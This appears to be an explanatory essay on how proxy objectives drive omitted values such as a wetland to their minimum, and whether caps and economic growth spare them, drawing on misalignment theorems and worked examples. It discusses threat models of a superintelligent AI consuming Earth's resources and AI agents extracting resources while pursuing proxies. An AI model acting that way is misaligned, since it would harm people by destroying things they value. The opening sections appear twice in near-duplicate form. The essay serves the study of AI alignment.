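# Capped objectives and surplus resources: what happens to the things an optimizer was not told to value

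## What does it mean for an objective to omit something, and to have a cap?

An optimizer is a process that searches the options open to it for the ones that score highest on some objective. Chess programs, firms that maximize profit and recommendation systems that rank videos by expected watch time are all optimizers. The objective a person gives an optimizer nearly always covers fewer things than that person cares about. A city might care about housing, clean water, birdsong and much else, but tell its planning software to maximize only the number of housing units built. An objective that depends on only some of the things people care about is called a proxy objective, and anything they value that it leaves out is called an omitted attribute.

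The omission does harm because housing and birdsong compete for the same land, and an optimizer with only housing in its objective has a reason to take that land and no reason to leave any. One natural remedy is to ask for a limited amount, say ten thousand units instead of as many as possible. If the city later grows rich enough to build ten thousand units many times over, there ought to be room for the birds as well. Whether that follows depends on the kind of limit, since the word "limit" can mean two quite different things.

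### A model with something left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, supplied the model that later work builds on. In it, a human wants to change the world but has to work through a robot. The human cares about L attributes of the world, so a state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, with higher numbers better. Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. A cost function C represents physical limits, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute while holding the others fixed raises C. The feasible set contains the states that satisfy both the cost condition and the lower bounds.

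Two functions then rank the states. True utility U depends on all L attributes. The proxy depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L, and the robot sees nothing else. Both functions are "strictly increasing". Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define this to mean that raising any one input by any positive amount, while the others stay fixed, raises the function's value.

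Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box. They assume that it moves only through feasible states and that its proxy score eventually approaches the highest feasible score, or climbs without limit where no highest score exists. (They also study robots that waste nothing or that leave omitted attributes untouched, which become relevant once there are spare resources to direct.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best feasible state has 5 of each, for a true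 utility of 20. The state that maximizes the proxy has about 7.1 each of ad revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14. When they plotted the course of such an optimization, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes they put into the proxy.

### Why the omitted attribute ends at its minimum

Their Theorem 1 is the general result behind this. If a proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions, and optimization converges to some state, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

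The proof is an exchange argument. The original compresses it into a few lines, and the philosopher Sven Neth writes out the steps in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose the optimizer has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound. Reducing that attribute slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it, but lowers the cost, which rises strictly in every attribute. Because cost is also continuous, one of the mentioned attributes can then be increased by a small amount without violating the constraint. That increase raises the proxy score, so the state the optimizer settled on was not optimal.

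The theorem assumes that the omitted attribute uses resources the objective could use and contributes nothing to the objective in return. The optimizer doesn't have to dislike the attribute, or even represent it. The assumption can fail. If a wetland filters the water that a factory runs on, then up to a point more wetland makes the factory's output cheaper to produce, and an optimizer that counts only output will keep that much wetland.

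The theorem is also about where optimization ends, so, as Neth points out, it doesn't show how fast omitted attributes decline unless one assumes more about the path the optimizer takes. But it is more general than it first looks, because it requires only the proxy to be strictly increasing and allows true utility to have any shape.

### One output and one wetland

The smallest complete example has two attributes. An optimizer is told to value an output x but is not told to value a wetland y. Both draw on a budget R, so x + y ≤ R, and neither can fall below zero. In the model's notation, C = x + y − R and both lower bounds are 0. The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (R, 0) and (0, R).

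Let the proxy be x itself. With R = 8 and a starting point of 5 units of output and 3 of wetland, the optimizer can turn one unit of wetland into one of output and raise its score from 5 to 6. It can do this twice more, and it stops at x = 8, y = 0. With R = 80 it stops at x = 80, y = 0, and in general it stops at x = R, y = 0, because each unit of wetland converted raises the score by one however much output there already is.

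Only raising the wetland's lower bound changes this. If a law forbids shrinking the wetland below 3 units, the optimizer stops at x = R − 3, y = 3. The law saves exactly 3 units, and someone had to think of the wetland to write it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If people cared only slightly about the wetland, they might give it up themselves. The paper therefore adds a second, stronger theorem, which shows that true utility eventually falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. For every utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, and some omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low lower bound.

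Neth finds those conditions too weak to guarantee harm in a given case, because the actual lower bounds may not be low enough. In his example, people care about happiness and beauty equally, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimization ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If people start with 3 of each, their total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if they start with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth also finds the conditions too strong, because they exclude every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies plainly can fail for people with such utilities too. He proposes a simpler test, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Where that holds, optimizing the proxy must in the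 end leave people worse off than they started.

This seems to me the more useful condition, because one can check it against a growing budget.

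## What does it mean for an objective to omit something, and to have a cap?

An optimizer is a process that searches its available options for those that score highest on some objective. Examples include a chess program, a firm that maximizes profit, and a recommendation system that ranks videos by expected watch time. The objective someone gives an optimizer nearly always covers fewer things than that person cares about. City planners might care about housing, clean water, birdsong and much else, but tell their software to maximize only the number of housing units built. A proxy objective is the function given to the optimizer, which depends on only some of the things people care about. An omitted attribute is anything people value that does not appear in the proxy.

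The omission does harm because housing and birdsong compete for the same land. An optimizer with only housing in its objective has a reason to take the land and no reason to leave any. One remedy is to ask for a limited amount of housing, say ten thousand units, instead of as much as possible. If the city later grows rich enough to build many times that number, there should be room for the birds too. Whether there is depends on the kind of limit, since "limit" can mean two quite different things.

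### A model with something left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supplied the model that later work builds on. In it, a human who wants to change the world has to act through a robot. The human cares about L attributes of the world, so a state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, with higher numbers better. Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. A cost function C represents physical limits, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute while holding the others fixed increases C. The feasible set contains all states that meet the cost condition and respect the lower bounds.

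Two functions then rank the states. True utility U depends on all L attributes. The proxy depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L, and the robot has only the proxy to guide it. Both functions are strictly increasing, which Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* to mean that the function's value goes up whenever any one input goes up and the others stay the same.

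Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box. They assume that it moves only through feasible states and that its proxy score eventually approaches the highest feasible score, or climbs without limit where no highest score exists. (They also study robots that waste nothing or that leave omitted attributes untouched, which become relevant once there are spare resources to direct.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best feasible state has 5 of each, for a true utility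 of 20. A proxy that adds revenue and engagement is highest at about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted such an optimization, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, and it ended in a loss whichever two attributes they put into the proxy.

### Why the omitted attribute ends at its minimum

The general result behind this is their Theorem 1. For any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, if optimization converges to some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

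The proof is an exchange argument. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, writes out steps that the original compresses into a few lines. Suppose the optimizer has reached the highest feasible proxy score in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound. Reducing that attribute slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it. It also lowers the cost, because cost rises strictly in every attribute, and this creates slack in the constraint. Because cost is continuous, a small enough increase in one of the mentioned attributes fits within that slack and raises the proxy score. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher score, which contradicts the assumption.

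The theorem assumes that the omitted attribute uses up resources the objective could use and contributes nothing to the objective in return. The optimizer doesn't have to dislike the attribute or even represent it. This assumption can fail. If a wetland filters the water that a factory runs on, then up to a point, more wetland reduces the resources the factory needs for each unit of output, and an optimizer that counts only output will keep that much wetland.

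The theorem also describes where optimization ends. As Neth points out, deriving how fast omitted attributes decline requires further assumptions about the path the optimizer takes. The theorem is more general than it first looks, since only the proxy, and not true utility, has to be strictly increasing.

### One output and one wetland

The simplest example has two attributes, an output x and a wetland y. People value both, but the designers tell the optimizer to value x and do not mention y. Both draw on a budget R, so x + y ≤ R, and neither can fall below zero. In the model's notation, C = x + y − R and both lower bounds are 0. The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (R, 0) and (0, R).

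Let the proxy be x itself. With R = 8 and a starting point of 5 units of output and 3 of wetland, the optimizer can convert one unit of wetland into one of output and raise its score from 5 to 6. It can do this twice more, and it stops at x = 8, y = 0. The same happens at every R, because converting wetland into output always raises the score. With R = 80, the optimizer stops at x = 80, y = 0.

A higher floor would change this. If a law forbids shrinking the wetland below 3 units, the lower bound on y is 3 and the optimizer stops at x = R − 3, y = 3. The law protects exactly those 3 units, and somebody had to think of the wetland to write it.

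Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If people cared only slightly about the wetland, they might give it up themselves. A second theorem therefore draws a stronger conclusion, that optimizing the proxy will eventually push true utility down to any given level, however low. This requires two further conditions. For every level of utility, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and reach that level must form a closed and bounded set, and some omitted attribute must have a low enough lower bound.

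Neth finds those conditions both too weak and too strong. They are too weak to guarantee harm in a given case, because the actual lower bounds may not be low enough. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness (x) and beauty (y), the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimization ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If people start with 3 of each, their total utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if they start with 2 of each, it rises slightly from 4. The conditions are too strong because they exclude every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail people with such utilities too. Neth proposes a simpler test, Actual Balance, which is met when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it sits at its minimum is worse than today. When the test is met, optimizing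 the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started.

Whether Actual Balance holds as the budget R grows depends on whether output can make up for lost wetland. Suppose true utility is √x + √y. The starting point of 5 and 3 is worth about 3.97, and with R = 8 the optimizer's final state is worth only 2.83. Once R passes about 16, the final state is worth more than the starting point, even with no wetland. An even split would still be much better, worth 12.6 at R = 80 compared with 8.9 for the final state. No amount of output compensates for losing something like breathable air, so in that case Actual Balance holds at every R.

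Adding the wetland to the proxy would not by itself fix the problem. Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute people care about and are wrong only in how they trade one against another. They prove that when the feasible set is bounded, some such proxy leads to the efficient state people like least, where "efficient" means that no attribute can rise without another falling. In the wetland example, the proxy 2x + y includes both attributes but is still maximized at x = R, y = 0. The proof shows that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

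### Growth

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the constraint is fixed. Growth would loosen it, so every state that was feasible would remain feasible and new ones would be added. In the wetland example, R rises and the triangle gets larger. A society with 5 units of output and 3 of wetland whose budget goes from 8 to 16 could double both, or keep its 3 units of wetland and have 13 of output. Growth makes it possible to have more of one thing without having less of another. But Theorem 1 still applies to each larger triangle, and with x as the proxy, the optimizer takes none of these options.

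In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the same omission in an expanding economy controlled by a very capable AI. Output goes either to new capital or to consumption, and the AI values only one of the two parts of consumption. The other part uses resources without adding to the AI's score, so the AI sets it to its minimum, typically zero. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this part might include fresh water, oxygen and a survivable air temperature.

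They add a variant that matters to anyone who hopes growth will help, in which the two parts of consumption come bundled together until a new technology separates them. People survive only until that technology is discovered. In the wetland example, output might depend on marsh water until an invention removes the need. The invention is growth in the strict sense, since it only adds options. But the options it adds have high output and no wetland, and those options score highest on x.

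### Bounded and satiable objectives

An objective is bounded if there is some number that its value never exceeds. It is satiable if there is a finite amount at which it reaches its highest value and beyond which it is flat. That amount is the cap. Every satiable objective is bounded, but a bounded objective can go on creeping towards its ceiling for ever without arriving. Three proxies for the wetland example show the difference:

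| Output x | x (unbounded) | 1 − e^(−x/5) (bounded, never satiated) | min(x, 10) (satiable, cap at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.632 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.865 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.982 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.99995 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.999999998 | 10 |

Economists often use bounded functions that never stop rising. Growiec and Prettner use a standard utility function of consumption whose shape depends on θ, the degree of risk aversion. Most of the empirical estimates they draw on put θ above 1, in which case more consumption always adds utility, but in shrinking amounts, and the total never exceeds 1/(θ − 1). With θ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/consumption, so consumption of 10 yields 0.9 and consumption of 1,000 yields 0.999.

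The reason to bound utility is that unbounded utility leads to paradoxes when outcomes depend on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a theory in which an action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility and is indifferent between actions that tie. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the game pays 2^n units of utility if that takes n flips. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the total, so the game has infinite expected utility and a maximizer should give up any finite prize to play. A bounded utility function avoids this problem.

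A bound therefore changes how an optimizer gambles. Given a choice between a certain 10 units of output and an even chance of 40 or nothing, a maximizer of x takes the gamble (an expected score of 20 against 10), while a maximizer of 1 − e^(−x/5) takes the certain 10 (0.86 against 0.50). When outcomes are certain, the bound changes nothing, because x and 1 − e^(−x/5) rank every pair of states alike. As Neth points out, squeezing an unbounded function into a bounded one can leave the order of states unchanged. Since 1 − e^(−x/5) is continuous and strictly increasing, Theorem 1 applies in full and again gives x = R, y = 0 at every R. With R = 100, converting the last unit of wetland raises the score by less than a billionth, but a maximizer still converts it because the theorem requires only that the score rise.

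The proxy min(x, 10), by contrast, is continuous and never falls as x rises, but it is not strictly increasing, as Theorem 1 requires. This makes no difference while R is 10 or less, because every feasible amount of output is at or below the cap. Each further unit still counts, and the optimizer strips the wetland just as it would with no cap. With R = 15, consider the state with 10 units of output and 5 of wetland. Removing a little wetland still frees resources, and a little more output still fits into the budget, but the score stays at 10. The last step of the exchange proof therefore fails, and the theorem no longer forces y to zero. The objective does not keep y above zero either, since 15 units of output and no wetland also scores 10, as does every feasible state in between. What happens to the wetland as R grows further therefore depends on something other than the objective.

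## Does growth spare the omitted attributes once the cap is reached?

Once the budget passes the cap of 10, the proxy min(x, 10) no longer has a single best state. At R = 15, the states with the top score form a triangle with corners at (10, 0), (15, 0) and (10, 5). The wetland can be any size from 0 to 5 in these states. The corner (10, 5) is presumably what people hoped for when they chose the cap. At (15, 0), the whole wetland has been turned into output above the cap, which adds nothing to the score. At (10, 0), the wetland is gone and 5 units of the budget are unused.

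The triangle of optimal points grows with the budget R. Its corners are (10, 0), (R, 0) and (10, R − 10), so it covers a share ((R − 10)/R)² of the feasible set, which is a ninth at R = 15, a quarter at R = 20 and 81% at R = 100. In a rich enough economy, nearly every feasible point is optimal. Growth therefore allows the wetland to survive but does not guarantee it at any R. The optimizer's choice within the triangle depends on its tie-breaking rule, which selects among options that the objective scores equally.

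Growth can also come too late to save an omitted attribute. Suppose the budget starts at 8, with 5 units of output and 3 of wetland, and grows by 3% a year. The budget takes about seven and a half years to pass 10, and until then the optimizer's best state has no wetland. It takes about 16 years to cover both 10 units of output and the original 3 of wetland. If the wetland is a peat bog that took thousands of years to form, the later surplus cannot quickly restore it.

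An optimizer that starts when R is already 15 has an easier task, since it can raise output from 5 to 10 with idle budget alone, but nothing in the objective makes it use that budget first. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this point to a superintelligent AI whose goals require only a few solar systems' worth of resources. It would still start on Earth, and its most straightforward way to reach the other resources would be to extract those on Earth.

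### Objectives that only creep towards a ceiling

None of this room opens up for 1 − e^(−x/5), which never stops rising. The picture changes if the objective also charges for production. Let it subtract c for every unit of output, to stand for energy, wear or effort, so that the optimizer maximizes 1 − e^(−x/5) − cx. It now gains from another unit only while the slope e^(−x/5)/5 exceeds c. Setting the two equal gives the stopping point

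x = 5 ln(1/(5c)).

If c is 0.2 or more, the first unit takes more to produce than it returns, so the optimizer makes nothing. At c = 0.001 it stops at about 26.5 units, and at c = 0.000001 it stops at about 61. Each unit then takes a thousandth as much to produce, and the optimizer makes little more than twice as many.

With a budget of 50 and c = 0.001, about 23.5 units are left over. If technical progress then cuts c to 0.000001 and the budget stays at 50, the optimizer's stopping point rises to 61 units, which is more than the budget allows, so it turns the whole wetland into output. Growth therefore harms the wetland when it makes production cheaper and helps it when it enlarges the budget. In this example, the budget effect should be larger in the long run. Each tenfold fall in c raises the stopping point by 11.5 units, so if c falls at a steady percentage rate, the stopping point rises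 by a steady amount each year, and a compounding budget will eventually exceed it.

This reassuring result depends on the exponential function, however. Growiec and Prettner's function, 1 − 1/x, approaches its ceiling much more slowly. With the same charge c per unit of x, the optimizer stops at x = 1/√c.

| Cost per unit, c | Output absorbed by 1 − e^(−x/5) | Output absorbed by 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|
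| 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| 0.000001 | 61.0 | 1,000 |

Here a tenfold fall in c multiplies the stopping point by about 3.2. If costs fall by 4% a year, the amount absorbed grows by about 2% a year, and a budget that also grows by 2% never overtakes it. Whether a bounded objective will leave anything over depends on how fast it flattens out, so knowing that it has a ceiling is not enough.

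A per-unit penalty also prevents overproduction under the satiable proxy. With min(x, 10) − cx and any c between 0 and 1, the optimizer makes exactly 10 units, because an eleventh would lower its score. The triangle of optimal outcomes shrinks to its left-hand edge, from (10, 0) to (10, R − 10). This rules out draining the wetland to make more than 10 units, but not draining it for some other reason or for none, since y still appears nowhere in the objective.

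### One component without a cap

So far the optimizer has had only one thing to produce, but real objectives usually have several parts. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a single insatiable part makes the whole objective insatiable. Its example is a person who wants oxygen and also wants to improve the world. The desire for oxygen is easily met, but the desire to improve the world is not, so the person will go on wanting resources however much oxygen there is.

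In the wetland example, suppose a second output z draws on the same budget, so that x + y + z ≤ R, and the proxy is min(x, 10) + 0.000001z. Once x reaches 10, the optimizer puts everything else into z, because each unit of z adds a millionth of a point and more wetland adds nothing. At every R above 10, the triangle of optimal states shrinks to the single point x = 10, z = R − 10, y = 0. The exchange argument behind Theorem 1 needs only one included attribute that always raises the score, so capping all the others does not protect y.

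According to the supplement, the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard to satisfy. If an objective had 20 independent parts, each with a 5% chance of having no cap, the chance that all 20 were capped would be only about 36%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the parts of a trained system's goals may not be independent or simply add up.

For an objective that people write down themselves, there is a fairly cheap answer, which is to cap the total instead of the parts. The proxy min(x + 0.000001z, 10) is satiable whatever goes inside the brackets, and at R = 15 it again leaves room for 5 units of wetland. This helps only where designers control the form of the whole objective. (The supplement also argues that an AI with one simple, satiable goal might keep using resources to make sure it had met the goal and to defend the result, which is a separate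 problem from the shape of the objective.)

### Caps that move

People rarely keep a target fixed at 10 as they get richer. Suppose the target starts at 10 and grows by 3% a year, while the budget starts at 15 and grows by 2%. The surplus is 5 at first, about 4.2 after 20 years and 0.5 after 40. The target catches up with the budget after about 42 years, at roughly 34 units, when the budget has more than doubled. From then on, the optimizer's only best state is y = 0, as it was below the cap. If the target had also grown at 2%, a third of the budget would have stayed free indefinitely.

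The effect of growth therefore depends on whether the target outgrows the budget, and that depends on how people set the target. A target set as a share of the economy grows exactly as fast as the economy. In NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), the allies commit to investing 5% of GDP a year in defence and security. The sum required rises with GDP, but the commitment leaves the other 95% for other uses. Several share targets together can still use up the whole budget. If every ministry has a share and the shares add up to 100%, there is no surplus at any R, and anything without a ministry gets nothing. A badly worded share target can also be met by destroying what it omits. If output must make up 90% of everything in use, x/(x + y), an optimizer with 10 units of output and 3 of wetland can meet the target by draining most of the wetland.

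Growth-rate targets are more demanding than target shares, because each year's growth raises the base for the next. Chu, Chen and Baptista (2026), in *Beijing puts AI, tech investments first in five-year plan*, report both kinds from the same Chinese parliamentary session. The government aims for economic growth of 4.5–5% in 2026 and for "core digital economy industries" to reach 12.5% of GDP, and it announced increases of 7% in research and development and in the defence budget. The economy can reach the 12.5% share and then hold it, but growth of 7% a year has no final level. If research spending kept rising at that rate in an economy growing by 5%, its share of GDP would double in about 37 years, and in principle it would eventually take up the whole economy. A government would change course long before that, but an optimizer with the 7% written into its objective would not.

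Some human wants also have moving targets. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He expected absolute needs to reach a point, perhaps within a century, where people would rather turn their energies to non-economic purposes. He was less hopeful about relative needs, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". Absolute needs here have a fixed cap, and relative needs have one that rises with R. Relative targets are worse for the omitted attributes than a cap growing at 3%, because there may be no budget at which everyone meets them. If two optimizers are each told to produce 10% more than the other, at least one of them falls short at any R and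 has a use for whatever is left.

*Managers with a history of good results get more flexible performance targets* (Van der Stede, 2015) describes a survey of pay practices at 666 entities, which found that firms adjust earnings targets differently depending on a manager's record. For managers with weaker records, firms raised targets after a success and rarely lowered them after a miss. For managers with good records, firms were reluctant to raise targets and commonly lowered them after a miss. The survey therefore found the common belief that business targets ratchet, rising after a success but not falling after a miss, to be half true.

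Targets also tended to stay about equally difficult over time, so they must have risen when firms' capacity grew. This finding concerns earnings targets in bonus plans and may not carry over to the objectives people give to machines, but it suggests that leaving a cap unchanged for decades takes some deliberate restraint.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents take up a growing quantity of resources while pursuing proxy metrics. Capital grows by whatever output remains after human consumption, depreciation and this extraction. The paper argues that if extraction grows faster than productivity, measured GDP can rise sharply while the surplus available to people shrinks, because the agents' transactions count as output. It predicts that this will end in a sudden shock more often than in a gradual decline. The paper assumes that extraction outpaces productivity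 and doesn't estimate how likely that is. Its argument is still a practical reason for caution in using the national accounts to measure R, since a budget that grows from 15 to 30 helps the wetland only if the extra 15 is free for other uses.

### Losing the wetland and being worse off

An optimizer can drive an omitted attribute to its minimum without making people worse off. In one of Neth's examples, people value x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. The optimizer reduces x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires, which is also what people would have chosen. The same is true for any budget.

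Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 is meant to identify the cases where people do lose. Its closed-and-bounded condition, called compactness, loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no general guarantee that an incomplete proxy does unlimited harm.

They also give a more concrete test, based on what they call sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by what that little more costs. Compactness follows if three things are true:

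- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- the cost of an extra unit of any attribute never falls below some positive minimum.

None of this depends on the size of the budget. Raising R only shifts the cost function by a constant, so if the test holds today, it will still hold after growth, and Theorem 2 will still apply.

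A larger budget does change how much the theorem implies about a given case. Neth objects that compactness is too weak because the lower bounds may stop the damage early. Replace the 20 in his happiness-and-beauty constraint with a budget K, so that 2^x + 2^y ≤ K, and start from 3 of each, worth 6 in total. At K = 20, the optimizer's final state is worth less than 6 even though beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness also holds at K = 1,000, but people end up worse off than they began only if beauty can fall to about −4.

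Neth uses the same example to show that compactness is also too strong, this time mapping the total x + y to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. The optimizer ends up in the same place as before, but compactness fails.

Besides Actual Balance, the comparison with today, he offers a weaker condition. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that is best for people, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. It implies only that optimizing an uncapped proxy misses the best outcome. Neth pairs the two conditions with two measures. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus that of the proxy's final state, and actual proxy loss is today's utility minus that of the final state. Growth pulls the two apart:

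| Budget K | Today (3 and 3) | Proxy's final state | Best feasible state | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| 65 | 6 | 6.00 | 10.04 | 4.04 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 9.96 | 17.93 | 7.97 | −3.96 |

By K = 1,000, people are much better off than when they started, but they are missing nearly half of what they could have had. The optimizer looks like a success compared with the past but a failure compared with what was possible, and it looks like a bigger failure as the world gets richer.

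If today's state is held fixed, growth can only weaken Actual Balance. A larger feasible set contains more states without the omitted attribute, and the condition fails if any of them is as good as today's. In the wetland example with true utility √x + √y, a start of 5 units of output and 3 of wetland stops satisfying the condition once R passes about 16. Actual Balance can hold again if the starting state is taken later, after people have divided the growth between output and wetland but before they hand control to the optimizer. If they reach 50 units of output and 30 of wetland, their starting state has utility 12.5, while the optimizer's final state has only 8.9. A society that keeps those proportions satisfies the condition at every R.

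Minimal Balance, by contrast, holds at every budget when utility is √x + √y, because the best state is always an even split. It can also begin to hold as people get richer. If true utility is 6√x + y, people with a budget of 9 or less would choose all output and no wetland, so an optimizer that counts only output gives them what they want. Above 9, they would spend every further unit on wetland. An objective that omits things people start to care about only once they are richer may therefore be harmless for years and then become harmful, even though nobody has changed it.

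### What the cap does to people's welfare

Both of Neth's conditions lead to harm through Theorem 1, which no longer applies once R exceeds the cap of a satiable proxy. The final state is also no longer unique, so Neth suggests considering the state with the lowest true utility among those that maximize the proxy. For the proxy min(x, 10), with true utility √x + √y and a starting value of 3.97, this test gives an awkward result for supporters of caps.

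| Budget R | Uncapped proxy x | Capped proxy, worst optimal state | Capped proxy, best optimal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 15 | 3.87 | 3.16 | 5.40 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 3.16 | 12.65 |

For every R from 10 upwards, the worst optimal state is (10, 0), with the wetland gone and the rest of the budget idle or wasted. Growth doesn't raise its value above 3.16, which is less than people had at the start. The uncapped optimizer turns the wetland into output that people also value, so by a worst-case standard the cap makes things worse.

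Judged by the best case, growth makes the omitted attributes much better off. Once R reaches 20, the even split has at least 10 units of output, so the state people like most is one of those that fully satisfy the optimizer. In this example, the cap replaces a mediocre, predictable outcome with a very wide range of possible outcomes, and growth extends only the top of that range. The worst case may be unlikely, since an optimizer would need some reason to clear a wetland and then leave the land unused. But a small penalty on output removes the incentive to make more than 10 units, which makes it more plausible that the optimizer would leave part of its budget idle.

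### When people can be satisfied too

The square-root utility assumes that people always want more of everything. If their wants are limited, growth could also help by making more states good enough for them. Cross and colleagues consider a world with finitely many states, each of which people value on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers can guarantee only that the proxy and people's true values differ on at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if pursuing it hard enough brings true value down to its lowest possible level, whatever method of optimization the agent uses.

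If people value no state at the maximum of 1, an error about a single state can be enough to make a proxy catastrophic. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches and can bring about four outcomes, the worst of which is a collision. If the proxy matches people's values for the other three outcomes but gives the collision the top score, the agent will cause the collision.

If people do value some states at 1 (the perfect states), and their values take at least three different levels, the designers have more leeway. A catastrophic proxy then exists only if β is at least (number of perfect states + 1) / (total number of states). If a proxy left even one perfect state at the top of the scale, an optimizer could end up there, so the proxy could not guarantee disaster. A catastrophic proxy must therefore be wrong about every perfect state and at least one terrible one.

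Growth can raise this threshold a lot. Suppose output and wetland come in whole units, and people regard any state with at least 5 units of output and 3 of wetland as perfect. At R = 8, only one of the 45 feasible states qualifies, and a proxy with an error rate of about 4% can be catastrophic. The error rate must reach 27% at R = 15, and 81% at R = 80, before a catastrophic proxy is possible. In this model, then, a rich society with modest wants can survive a very inaccurate objective.

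One reason not to rely on this too heavily, as Cross and colleagues point out, is that a proxy that isn't catastrophic can still lead to outcomes well below the best, depending on the optimizer. For example, the triangle for the capped proxy min(x, 10) contains both perfect states and states with no wetland.

The leeway also disappears in Cross and colleagues' continuous version of the model. There the designers guarantee that the proxy and true value differ by more than a tolerance α only with probability below β, and a catastrophic proxy exists however small α and β are. The construction adds a thin spike to the proxy at the state people like least. The existence of perfect states doesn't prevent this, because lowering the proxy by α at all of them keeps the guarantee and leaves the spike as the only maximum. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy is not particularly natural,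 and they prove only that it exists.

Capping the proxy at 1 − α would help against this spike. The marked-down perfect states and the tip of the spike would then get the same score, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the spike. When perfect states are common, an agent that chose uniformly at random among the tied states would almost always choose a perfect one.

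## What settles the choices a satiated optimizer is indifferent to?

Few optimizers pick uniformly at random among tied states, although assuming they do simplifies calculations. With the proxy min(x, 10), the choice within the triangle of tied states is more likely to depend on the optimizer's search order, which adequate plan it finds first, tendencies left over from training, or a slight penalty on effort. The designers may never have considered that these features could affect wetlands.

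Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015) describes a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option reaching a set threshold. This one gains utility from paperclips and can meet its threshold by pressing a button that makes one. It could press the button and stop, or it could first write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans meet the threshold. Armstrong argues that people who expect such an agent to do the minimum required haven't specified what "minimum required" means. A maximizer of min(x, 10) is in the same position once R passes 10.

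### Ties in working software

Ties are common in commercial optimization software. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three places left and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can fill all three places in four ways, by taking the twins and any one of the others or by taking the three others. At their default settings, the widely used solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always returned the three others, whatever the order of the variables. Demeulemeester and colleagues saw "no clear reason" for this. A school using either solver this way would turn the twins away every time, although it had expressed no preference against them.

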